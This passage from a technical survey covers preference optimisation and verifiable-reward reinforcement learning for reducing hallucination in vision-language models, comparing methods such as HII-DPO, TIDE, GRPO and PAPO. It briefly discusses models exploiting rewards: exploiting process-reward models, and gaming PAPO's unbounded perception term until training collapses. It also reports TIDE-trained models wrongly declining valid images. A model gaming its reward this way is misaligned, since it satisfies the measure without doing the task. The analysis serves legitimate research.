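mDPO makes a model compare the true image with a random crop. Later methods choose the comparison image more carefully, give some words or pairs more weight than others, or train the model to decline when the image is missing or wrong.

### Images that provoke a hallucination

Instead of cropping the image at random, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HII-DPO*, remove one object that a model expects to see. Most kitchens have a sink, so a model may mention one even after someone has masked it in the photograph. The training pairs come from three steps:

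1. An object detector, Grounding DINO, finds an object from one of the 80 COCO classes, and a program masks it. The two steps repeat until the detector no longer finds the object.
2. The model to be trained describes the edited image ten times. The researchers keep the image if at least five descriptions mention the masked object.
3. The model then describes the edited image sentence by sentence. Two possible next sentences form a pair if one mentions only objects that the detector finds and the other mentions an object that it does not find.

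HII-DPO uses the ordinary DPO loss, with the edited image as input for both sentences. Since the expected object is missing from every edited image, a model could also lower the loss by mentioning fewer typical objects. AMBER's coverage score would help detect this, but the main results omit it.

HII-DPO reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions with a hallucinated object from 52.7% to 4.0% on Object HalBench and from 35.5% to 13.5% on AMBER. The model's score on VQAv2's short questions fell slightly, from 78.5 to 77.8. SENTINEL, which builds similar sentence pairs from unedited images, reached 5.5% on Object HalBench and 14.6% on AMBER. HII-DPO's lead on Object HalBench is only four or five of 300 descriptions, and it depends on the detector's confidence threshold. The rate was 4.0% with a threshold of 0.35, but 7.2% at 0.25 and 9.3% at 0.45, both worse than SENTINEL's.

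HII-DPO's advantage is larger on the researchers' own test of about 800 edited images that misled several models. The original LLaVA model mentioned the masked object in 68.6% of its descriptions. The rate was 53.2% after mDPO, 38.8% after SENTINEL and 18.8% after HII-DPO. The test favours HII-DPO because the test images and HII-DPO's training images come from the same editing procedure.

Yang and colleagues also used the edited pictures as rejected images, the way mDPO uses its crops, and added these comparisons to SENTINEL's data. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell further, from 5.5% to 1.5%, but scores on all four general tests dropped by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the loss penalises too much. If only the sink is missing from the edited image, a description of the kitchen is still mostly true, but training lowers the probability of the whole description.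 The model may then become brief and cautious.

### Several rejected images at once

With a single rejected image, a model may learn to check only one kind of difference. If the true image shows a red apple on a table and the rejected one a green apple, checking the colour is enough. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* introduces MISP-DPO, which compares the true image $I$ with three rejected images $I'_1, I'_2, I'_3$ at once. With $\ell(I,y_w)$ as the log-ratio of the chosen answer, the image loss is

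$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{\beta[\ell(I'_i,\,y_w) - \ell(I,\,y_w)]}\Big).$$

With one rejected image, this loss is the same as mDPO's image loss. With three, it starts at log 4, or 1.39. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratio is +2 for the true image. If the log-ratio drops to −3 for one rejected image and stays at +2 for the other two, the loss falls only to 1.28. If it drops to −3 for all three, the loss falls to 1.04. The loss therefore falls most when the model learns all the differences.

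The rejected images are ordinary COCO photographs. A small network breaks the difference between each candidate and the true image into a few features, which ideally correspond to properties such as colour or layout. A program then picks candidates that differ strongly from the true image, each in a different way.

The researchers trained three models on RLHF-V's corrections and averaged the relative improvement over nine measures:

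| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | +21.1% | +3.9% | +13.1% |
| mDPO | +0.2% | −1.2% | +10.5% |
| CHiP | +5.6% | −1.3% | +11.8% |
| Three random rejected images | +22.2% | −0.4% | +8.6% |
| MISP-DPO | +30.1% | +5.4% | +19.9% |

MISP-DPO has the highest average for every model, but the averages make some gains look larger than they are. For LLaVA, more than a third of the 30.1% gain comes from one HallusionBench measure, which rose from 12.3 to 24.8. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the strongest of the three models, MISP-DPO and plain DPO had the same hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, 11.5%. Training with three random images gave worse results than plain DPO on both Qwen models, so any benefit depends on which images the program picks.

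### Differences between images and within one image

*PEA-DPO* separates two ways in which a model can fail to use an image. Let $g(I,y)$ be the amount by which the image raises the log-probability of an answer, compared with the question alone. The model's preference for the chosen answer then has a text part and an image part:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,I)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,I)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \big[g(I,y_w) - g(I,y_l)\big].$$

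In across-image insensitivity, the bracket is about the same for the true image and for one that lacks the important content. The model might, for example, treat a picture of someone reading outdoors like a picture of a picnic. In within-image insensitivity, the bracket is close to zero for the true image, so the image supports the right and wrong answers about equally. The model might then call a screwdriver a toilet brush.

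The two problems can have the same cause. If the altered image gives the model no information, its bracket is zero. If the true image's bracket is about the same, it must also be close to zero, so across-image insensitivity then implies within-image insensitivity.

The training loss has a part for each symptom. One compares two answers to the true image, and the other compares the chosen answer's probability with the true image and with a rejected one. To make the rejected image, a program masks a random 9% of the picture, repeats this 30 times and keeps the version that CLIP rates as least similar to the original. The version of the loss used in the experiments needs no reference model. If $s(I,y)$ is the average log-probability per token, its image part is

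$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = \max\big(0,\; 4.5 - [s(I,y_w) - s(I',y_w)]\big).$$

This loss reaches zero only when the average token is about 90 times as likely with the true image as with the masked one ($e^{4.5} \approx 90$). Words such as "the" hardly depend on the image, so a model can rarely meet this target, and nearly every example keeps contributing to the loss. That may be one reason the trained model describes less of the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 53.6% to 4.3%, but its AMBER coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 46.7%.

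The paper compares ways of making the rejected image, keeping the rest of the method unchanged. The hallucination rate on AMBER was 10.3% with CLIP-selected masks, 11.3% with random crops, 12.3% with black images, 12.5% with rotated images and 14.1% with random blocks masking 30% of the image. With about 1,000 test images, the margin of error is larger than the lead over random crops but smaller than the lead over random blocks. In another test, on MMHal-Bench, one of the loss's two parts did almost as well alone as both together (38% against 36%, where lower is better). The table's labels don't make clear whether this was the image part.

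### Comparing prompts with and without a description

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, vary the text that accompanies the image. They use SENTINEL's pairs, which come with a correct description of the image, and compute the DPO margin $m$ with and without this description in the prompt. The difference is the contextual preference gain:

$$\text{CPG} = m_{\text{with}} - m_{\text{without}}.$$

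Models with a higher gain hallucinated less, but after ordinary DPO the gain was close to zero. Context-calibrated DPO therefore adds $-\log\sigma(\text{CPG})$ to the loss, along with an ordinary DPO loss for the prompt without the description. The extra DPO loss prevents the model from raising the gain just by doing worse without the description. Each margin compares two answers to the same prompt, so the term $c$ cancels and Liu and colleagues' objection to mDPO does not apply.

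Most of the improvement came from the descriptions rather than the new loss. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 27.4% after DPO without descriptions, 5.9% after DPO with them and 4.8% after context-calibrated DPO. The difference between the last two rates is about three of 300 test descriptions. Using extra text also improves the measure, so a high gain does not prove that a model relies on the image.

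### More credit for the words that matter

Ordinary DPO gives every word in an answer the same weight. Suppose the rejected answer is "A red bus stands at a stop on a wet road and three cyclists pass it", and only "three" is wrong. If the chosen answer has different wording, training lowers the probability of the 15 correct words as well as the wrong one.

RLHF-V gives extra weight to corrected passages, and HII-DPO and SENTINEL get a similar effect by comparing single sentences. CHiP, which Jinlan Fu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a loss that compares whole answers, segments and single tokens. It also adds an image comparison like mDPO's.

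In the MISP-DPO experiments, other researchers compared CHiP with plain DPO. CHiP gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a lower hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench than plain DPO did (34.0% against 37.5%), but a lower win rate on WildVision (12.2% against 18.4%). For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, plain DPO was better on both benchmarks. These results do not isolate the effect of token-level credit, because CHiP also includes the image comparison and the researchers trained it with different settings.

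### Unequal weights for pairs

Some pairs contain an obvious error, while others differ in a small detail. Three methods adjust $\beta$ for each pair according to how clear the difference is. In *MM-RLHF*, the measure of clarity is the reward margin $\delta$, the difference between the scores that the project's own reward model gives the two answers. Its dynamic reward scaling sets

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big[1 + w\,(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big].$$

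Here $\beta_0$ is the starting value, $w$ limits the increase and $k$ controls how quickly $\beta$ rises. With $\beta_0 = 0.1$, $w = 0.5$, $k = 0.5$ and a reward margin of 2,

$$\beta = 0.1 \times \big[1 + 0.5 \times (1 - e^{-1})\big] = 0.1 \times 1.316 \approx 0.13.$$

A margin of 0.2 would give a $\beta$ of 0.105, and no margin could raise $\beta$ above 0.15. This limit keeps a very large score difference from dominating training.

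In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) estimate how clear each preference pair is without a trained reward model. They measure how much better the chosen answer matches the image than the rejected one does, according to CLIP, and how much more probable it is, according to LLaVA. They convert both differences to a scale from 0 to 1, average them with weights that reflect how often each measure ranks pairs correctly, and add 1. They then multiply a starting $\beta$ of 0.2 by the result, so $\beta$ stays near 0.2 for the hardest pairs and approaches 0.4 for the clearest.

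Both papers' formulas raise $\beta$ for clear pairs, but with apparently opposite aims. *MM-RLHF* does this to give clear pairs more influence, since their labels are more reliable. Qiu and colleagues want to give clear pairs less influence, because they found that models overfit to them and learn little from hard ones.

This is possible because of how the DPO loss weights each pair's gradient. If $d$ is the difference between the log-ratios of the two answers, the gradient is scaled by $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta d)$. The table compares an ordinary pair with the clear pair from the example above.

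| Difference $d$ | Strength with $\beta = 0.10$ | Strength with $\beta = 0.13$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.050 | 0.066 |
| 11 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.009 |

A higher $\beta$ increases the pair's weight at first and reduces it once the model has learned the pair. The formulas therefore do not conflict, since each paper describes one phase of this effect. Which phase matters more depends on how far training goes. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, rewards for the clearest pairs grew more slowly than with plain DPO, which fits their explanation.

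The papers disagree about which pairs are most useful, and the evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B separately on four groups of pairs, from hardest to clearest. When CLIP determined the groups, the hallucination rates on Object HalBench were 41.3%, 43.0%, 51.0% and 52.7%, so harder pairs worked better. When LLaVA's probabilities determined them, the rates were 46.7%, 42.3%, 48.3% and 46.3%, with no clear trend. They point out that the hardest group contains pairs whose "rejected" answer is correct, which supports favoring reliable pairs, as *MM-RLHF* does.

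If clear pairs caused the overfitting, removing them should also help. Dropping the clearest 10–50% lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 0.6 to 5 points, but accuracy on SEED-Bench, a general multiple-choice test, fell from about 58% to 50–52%. With DA-DPO, accuracy rose to 64.8%, close to the original model's 66.1%. This may also be because DA-DPO raises $\beta$ for almost every pair, to about 0.3 on average. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point and so protects its general abilities. A comparison with plain DPO at a fixed $\beta$ of 0.3 would help test this explanation.

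*DAMA* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this problem by dividing each pair's clarity score by a value based on the dataset's average, which keeps the typical $\beta$ near 0.1. It also adjusts $\beta$ for each batch of pairs, raising it when the model separates chosen from rejected answers more strongly than in recent batches. It excludes the pairs in each batch with the most extreme differences.

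On the same 22,000 pairs, plain DPO gave LLaVA-1.5-7B an Object HalBench rate of 21.7% and DAMA gave it 9.1%. Adjusting for the clarity of each pair lowered the rate only to 17.5%, while the batch adjustment alone lowered it to 12.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from tracking the model's progress. (The abstract describes "reductions" of 90.0% and 95.3%, but these are roughly the shares of descriptions and object mentions without hallucinations.)

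### MM-RLHF's results on 27 benchmarks

*MM-RLHF* tests its data and its training method together on three models and 27 benchmarks. These are some of the results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B:

| Area | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | LLaVA-Bench | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| Reading text | OCRBench | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| Mathematics | MathVerse | 16.4 | 18.5 |
| Documents | DocVQA | 84.3 | 86.1 |
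| General knowledge | MMStar | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| Diagrams | AI2D | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| Video | Video-MME, without captions | 58.3 | 58.3 |
| High resolution | MME-RealWorld, English | 48.4 | 47.0 |
| High resolution | MME-RealWorld, Chinese | 54.0 | 53.4 |
| Real-world scenes | RealWorldQA | 66.4 | 65.8 |

The model improved most clearly in conversation, which is closest to what the annotators judged. Many other scores rose by less than a point. The model got slightly worse on all three measures in the high-resolution and real-world tests. The smallest LLaVA-OneVision model, with half a billion parameters, also got worse on all three, while a one-billion-parameter InternVL2 model improved on two.

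Mathematics and text reading also improved, so preference training can help with more than hallucination and conversation. These results do not show how much dynamic reward scaling contributed, because the training also included a supervised loss on the chosen answers, and the researchers searched for the best weight for that loss and the best learning rate.

### Training a model to decline

TIDE (Ahmed et al., October 2026) teaches a model to decline to answer when the image is blank or wrong, whereas the methods described so far teach it to give better answers about images.

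They argue that ordinary training barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The lowest possible average loss is $H(A \mid Q,V)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains when a model uses both question and image. Without the image it is $H(A \mid Q)$. Ignoring the image therefore costs

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V) = I(A;V \mid Q),$$

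which is the information that the image adds to the question. Suppose the wording of a yes/no question allows a model to guess correctly 95% of the time, and the image settles the matter. Ignoring the image then adds only 0.20 to the average loss, compared with 0.69 if the question gave no clue. Ordinary training data also contain no blank or mismatched images, so nothing in the loss discourages a model from answering as if it had seen the right one.

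TIDE's proposed remedy has two stages. The theory for the first stage uses a loss that compares the right image $v_0$ with $K-1$ wrong ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{p_\theta(a \mid q,v_0)}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} p_\theta(a \mid q,v_k)}.$$

A model that ignores the image gives the answer $a$ the same probability for every image, so its loss is always $\log K$, or 1.61 with five images. Ahmed and colleagues prove that if the image carries any information about the answer, no such model can minimise this loss and the ordinary loss together.

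The main experiments, however, did not use this loss. Their first stage trains the projector to match each question's vector to its image's vector without using the answer, and the theorem does not cover this. Training with the theorem's loss left the mirage rate close to the original model's. The theorem therefore shows a weakness in ordinary training but does not explain TIDE's success.

The second stage is simple supervised training on 3,000 questions. Each question appears four times: with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The model learns to answer in the first case and to decline in the other three. This stage seems to account for nearly all of the improvement. Used alone in a development test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it lowered the mirage rate from 0.447 to 0.061. The first stage alone raised the rate on the main test from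 0.450 to 0.726.

Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models in 15 runs, repeating some with different random seeds. The mirage rate on blank and wrong images was between 0.450 and 0.882 before training and between 0.029 and 0.181 afterwards. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average over four runs fell from 0.739 to 0.004 on black images, but only from 0.375 to 0.244 on wrong images of the same kind. The model still has trouble noticing, for example, that an X-ray belongs to another patient.

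Training also makes the model wrongly decline more valid images. The four Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of them, compared with 2.6% before training. The rate was higher in one InternVL3-8B run, which declined 44.3% of valid images and saw its accuracy fall from 52.9% to 35.9%.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often users send a blank or wrong image. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests have one, in the same mix as in the test. At the average rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TIDE would reduce mirages from about four or five to one, but the model would decline about 147 valid requests instead of 26. That might be acceptable for medical scans but probably not for a general chatbot. The balance can be adjusted after training. Making the first word of a refusal less likely lowered one run's wrong-refusal rate from 0.292 to 0.100 but raised its mirage rate from 0.060 to 0.103.

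Further experiments varied the training examples. Training only on valid images raised the mirage rate from 0.447 to 0.964, as expected from the argument about ordinary training. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images left the rate at 0.773. Wrong images picked at random worked as well as deliberately similar ones (0.058 against 0.061). HII-DPO and *PEA-DPO* gained from choosing images carefully, but they train a model to describe details correctly, not to notice that the whole image is wrong.

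A separate detector can also catch wrong images without retraining the model. A filter based on SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, matched TIDE's mirage rate of 0.060 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with slightly fewer wrong refusals. TIDE kept more correct answers on valid images than the filter did (0.454 against 0.384), but the model without TIDE training had 0.552. TIDE did not improve accuracy on HallusionBench, so learning to decline did not make the model better at interpreting valid images.

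### Comparing the methods

On Object HalBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B has a hallucination rate of 4.0% with HII-DPO, 4.3% with PEA-DPO and 4.8% with context-calibrated DPO. These rates correspond to about 12, 13 and 14 of 300 descriptions, so the differences are too small to rank the methods. The papers also measure the same models differently. For example, the seven-billion-parameter RLAIF-V model has a rate of 7.8% in the HII-DPO paper, 10.5% in the DAMA paper and 16.0% in the PEA-DPO paper.

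Comparisons within a paper are more reliable than comparisons across papers, because the model, data and test stay the same. The table shows Object HalBench hallucination rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B after training with plain DPO and with a modified version of DPO on the same preference pairs.

| Training pairs | Plain DPO | Modified objective |
|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL, with descriptions | 5.9% | 4.8% (context-calibrated DPO) |
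| RLAIF-V | 21.7% | 9.1% (DAMA) |
| BPO, made by weakening the image or adding errors | 43.3% | 39.7% (DA-DPO) |
| VLFeedback, 10,000 pairs | 49.0% | 48.3% (DA-DPO) |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 58.3% | 48.0% (DA-DPO) |

The modified objective did better in every row, although the researchers who proposed it ran each comparison. The differences between rows are much larger than the differences within them. Plain DPO on SENTINEL's pairs gave a far lower hallucination rate than DA-DPO on any of its three datasets. The choice of data seems to matter more than the choice of objective for reducing hallucination in this model.

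Direct comparisons between modified objectives are rare. Qiu and colleagues followed mDPO's procedure for selecting their 10,000 VLFeedback pairs, so their results can be compared with mDPO's published results on similar data. mDPO had the lower hallucination rate on both Object HalBench (35.7% against 48.3%) and AMBER (24.5% against 29.7%). The two methods could also be combined, since mDPO adds an image comparison and Qiu and colleagues' method adjusts $\beta$.

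The MISP-DPO experiments come closest to a broad comparison, with five training methods, three models and one dataset. However, their ranking of DPO and mDPO is the reverse of the mDPO paper's. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 37.5% with plain DPO and 49.8% with mDPO, whereas the mDPO paper reports 65% with DPO and 54% with mDPO. The two sets of experiments used different training pairs and graders. The MISP-DPO researchers also kept mDPO's original $\beta$ of 0.1 but chose 0.5 for their own method after trying several values on MMHal-Bench itself. A fair ranking would require tuning every method equally, on data other than the final test.

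## Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

DPO and its variants learn from pairs of answers that a person or a model has already judged. If a question has a known answer, such as the length of a side in a geometry diagram, a program can judge the model's answers during training. The model writes several answers, and the program compares each final result with the correct one to set the reward. Researchers usually call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It drew wide attention in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a text-only reasoning model. By March, several groups had applied it to images.

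### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of these groups used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, and this network is usually about as large as the policy. GRPO saves that cost by comparing each answer with other answers to the same question:

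1. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the question and image.
2. A rule gives each answer a reward $R_i$, typically 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A program computes each answer's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average.
4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

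The advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including the tokens of a mistaken step that happened not to affect the result.

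The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\Big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of its token $t$ divided by the probability when the model wrote it. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, making a token in a right answer more likely stops increasing the objective once its probability has risen by 20%. This keeps one group of answers that happened to score well from changing the model too much.

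Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions with lopsided results. If only one of eight answers is right, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1 for each correct answer when four are right. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias that some researchers remove. But removing it also reduces the relative weight of a rare success on a hard question, which may be the most useful example in the batch.

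If all eight answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. Meng, Du and colleagues (2025) drop such questions during training in *MM-Eureka*. When they kept these questions, accuracy rose at first and then fell almost to zero.

### What a rule can and cannot reward

Checkable rewards ease the shortage of preference data because they need only questions with known answers. Meng and colleagues collected 15,616 illustrated mathematics problems from Chinese textbooks and exam papers. For *LMM-R1*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) started with an existing set of 360,000 problems and kept about 130,000 whose answer was a number or an option letter. Neither group needed people to compare answers. The checking program treats equivalent expressions as equal, so 1/2 matches 0.5. Many developers also add a small reward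 for putting the reasoning first and the answer in a marked place, as required.

A rule can check whether the model called the bananas in an image of a kitchen green, but not whether its description of the kitchen is complete, useful or pleasant to read. Zhang and colleagues give image description as an example of a task without a single correct answer. Rules also cannot check tone, tact or whether the amount of detail is right.

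Even where a rule exists, it usually checks only the final answer. A model that misreads a diagram but still gets the right number earns the full reward, and a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Meng and colleagues therefore trained only on fill-in-the-blank problems. A model can also earn the reward without using the image. Ye and colleagues trained models with grey rectangles in place of the diagrams, and the models still improved.

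Scoring each reasoning step would catch some of these errors. *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models* describes such "process rewards", but they generally come from a trained model, and the policy can learn to exploit that model like any other reward model.

### Learning to reason about images from text

*LMM-R1* trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 40,000 text-only mathematics problems, and the model's scores on image problems rose. It used PPO instead of GRPO, with rule-based rewards. The table compares this with training on 65,000 image problems, and with adding a second stage on images after the text stage. The average covers five image benchmarks, including MMStar and MathVista, a mixed test of mathematics and figures.

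| Training | Average | MM-Star | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 51.4% | 60.7% |
| Text-only mathematics | 39.4% | 55.2% | 61.4% |
| Image problems | 38.7% | 58.8% | 64.2% |
| Text, then geometry with diagrams | 39.3% | 54.4% | 59.0% |
| Text, then mixed image problems | 41.0% | 58.0% | 63.2% |

Text-only training most likely helped the model make better use of the information it could already extract from images. It can't have improved the extraction itself, because no image passed through the vision encoder during training. MathVerse, another of the five benchmarks, presents each problem in five versions that move information from the text into the picture. Accuracy rose by five to seven points on four of them, including one in which the diagram carries most of the information. On the fifth, which also puts the question in the picture, accuracy fell from 28.4% to 25.0%.

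That drop is about 27 of 788 problems, only slightly more than chance variation could explain. It may also reflect trouble reading the question rather than the diagram. A second training stage on geometry diagrams raised accuracy on this version to 36.7%. Training on the same diagrams without the text stage gave only 27.0%, so the two stages seem to complement each other.

Training on image problems worked better than training on text-only problems for the broader tests, MM-Star and MathVista. But it also shortened the model's answers from about 150 tokens to fewer than 80, while text-only problems lengthened them from about 600 to 800. Zhang and colleagues think the available image problems were too simple to require much reasoning. After training on them, the model also did slightly worse on two text-only tests.

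### Adding worked examples, or going straight to rewards

In *Vision-R1*, Huang, Jia and colleagues (2025) first taught their model to imitate long reasoning. They had a multimodal model describe each image, gave the description to DeepSeek-R1, and kept its reasoning if the final answer was correct. This produced 200,000 examples without human annotation, although DeepSeek-R1 never saw the images. They then trained the model with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and average answer length on the training problems.

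| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | Not reported |
| GRPO only | 50.7% | 1,285 |
| Imitation only | 44.5% | 3,566 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with a limit of 16,000 tokens | 47.7% | 3,107 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with limits of 4,000 and later 8,000 | 55.4% | 2,057 |

Imitation alone made the model write at length and get more answers wrong. The combination worked only when the researchers limited answer length early in training. Relaxing the limit later added just one point to the 54.3% achieved by keeping it at 4,000 tokens throughout. The short limit probably helped because the model's correct answers tended to be shorter.

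*MM-Eureka* skipped the imitation stage. GRPO, sampling eight answers per question, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on the researchers' own school test from 53.5% to 64.5%. Supervised training on the same problems reached 57.7%, or 57.1% with written-out solutions. GRPO used only mathematics problems, but the model also improved by 9 to 11 points in physics, chemistry and biology. On five mathematics benchmarks from other groups, the average gain was only about 2.5 points.

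The 32-billion-parameter version got better at problems that the original model had solved at least once in eight attempts, but the number of problems it never solved hardly changed. GRPO's formula may explain this, because a group of answers with no correct one gives no training signal. Meng and colleagues conclude that this training makes correct answers more likely but adds little new knowledge. Training can also improve some abilities while weakening others. The larger model's score on MathVista's geometry problems fell from 74.0% to 56.7% after the first stage, and a further stage with 2,000 geometry problems raised it only to 70.2%.

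### When longer reasoning drifts from the image

Models that reason at length may hallucinate more. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from. The reasoning models did worse overall on five tests of perception and hallucination. In one example, a reasoning model counted three people where there were four.

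The reasoning models also had lower attention weights on the visual tokens and higher ones on the words of the instruction, and the shift grew as the reasoning got longer. Attention weights set how much each earlier token contributes when the network combines their information. They are weak evidence about cause, because each new word takes a share of the total attention, so the image's share tends to fall even if the model has already extracted the relevant information from it.

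In a more direct test, Liu and colleagues varied the length of reasoning within the same model. They computed the average difference between the model's activations during long and short reasoning, then added or subtracted a small multiple of it as the model wrote. Accuracy generally rose with length and then fell, peaking at shorter lengths for perception tasks than for mathematics problems. Removing the content of the reasoning hurt both, so some reasoning helps even on questions about what is in the picture. The adjustment may have changed more than length, though, because the long reasoning probably often came from harder questions.

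The type of training seemed to matter too. On the 500 perception questions in the researchers' RH-Bench, the four seven-billion-parameter models trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 62.0% and used about 120 tokens of reasoning. The two that first learned to imitate written reasoning averaged 57.5% and used about 175 tokens. However, the models also differ in their training data, and Liu and colleagues describe their findings as observational.

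They also propose a single score, RH-AUC, for the balance between reasoning and perception. It is the area under a curve of perception accuracy against reasoning accuracy at several reasoning lengths, with both rescaled to between 0 and 1. Because of the rescaling, the score appears not to reflect a model's absolute accuracy. Ocean-R1-3B scores 0.53 and ThinkLite-VL-7B 0.52, although the larger model is 10.5 points more accurate on perception and 4.8 points more accurate on reasoning.

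### Rewards and losses that target perception

In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) examined 200 wrong answers from a Qwen2.5-VL-3B model trained with GRPO. They attributed 67% to misreading the image, such as assigning a label to the wrong side of a triangle. Most of the rest were errors in logic or arithmetic, or final answers that contradicted the reasoning. This fits the *LMM-R1* results, in which training without images improved reasoning and left perception as the likely bottleneck.

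One remedy is to reward perception separately. Some methods ask the model to draw a box around the relevant object and reward the overlap with the correct box. Others have it describe the image before reasoning and reward the description. Wang and colleagues object that these methods separate perception from reasoning too rigidly, and that many need another large model to compute the reward.

Their own method, PAPO, changes the objective instead. It hides about 60% of the image patches and measures how much the model's predictions for the same answer change:

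$$J_{\text{PAPO}} = J_{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,I_{\text{mask}})\big) - \eta_1 H - \eta_2 H_{\text{mask}}.$$

The $D_{\text{KL}}$ term grows as the model's predictions with the full image $I$ diverge from those with the masked image $I_{\text{mask}}$, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. $H$ and $H_{\text{mask}}$ measure the uncertainty of the predictions with the full and masked images, respectively. PAPO's image comparison resembles mDPO's, but PAPO applies it to answers the model has just written, whether they are right or wrong. The $D_{\text{KL}}$ term therefore rewards dependence on the image, and only the ordinary reward favours reading it correctly.

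The published gains of 4.4–17.5% are relative increases in the average over nine test scores, not percentage points. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

| Model and algorithm | Without the perception term | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% | 2.5 |
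| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% | 8.2 |

The largest gain is misleading because training without the perception term collapsed in that case. For the 7B model with GRPO, one counting test accounts for about 60% of the total improvement, with its score rising from 73.9% to 89.8%. The other eight scores rose by an average of 1.3 points. This pattern is still consistent with better perception, since counting depends on the image more than most mathematics problems do.

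Wang and colleagues also report 30.5% fewer perception errors. They seem to have retested questions the first model had failed. If so, a second attempt would have corrected some of the errors by chance.

NoisyRollout, a simpler change to the sampling, did at least as well on average. It has the model write some of its practice answers from slightly distorted images. This raised the 3B model's average from 47.9% to 50.6%, although four of the nine scores fell. Combining it with PAPO raised the average to 51.9%.

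A model can exploit the perception term too. Wang and colleagues estimate it as $\rho - \log\rho - 1$, where $\rho$ is the answer's probability with the full image divided by its probability with the masked one. The estimate has no upper limit: it is 0 when $\rho$ is 1, about 1.6 when $\rho$ is 4 and about 94 when $\rho$ is 100. With $\gamma$ at 0.04 instead of 0.02, the 3B model's average dropped to 34.4%. A 7B model that collapsed this way filled its reasoning with unrelated words. Penalising uncertain predictions prevented the collapse at moderate values of $\gamma$, but not at 0.04. Collapse was more likely with a completely black image than with a partly masked one.

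### Mixed preference optimisation in the InternVL models

The developers of the InternVL models took another route to better reasoning. Their mixed preference optimisation (MPO), which Weiyun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains on stored pairs from the MMPR dataset and adds three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = w_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + w_q\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} + w_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

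The weights $w$ set the influence of each part. Unlike the DPO loss, the quality loss judges each answer by itself:

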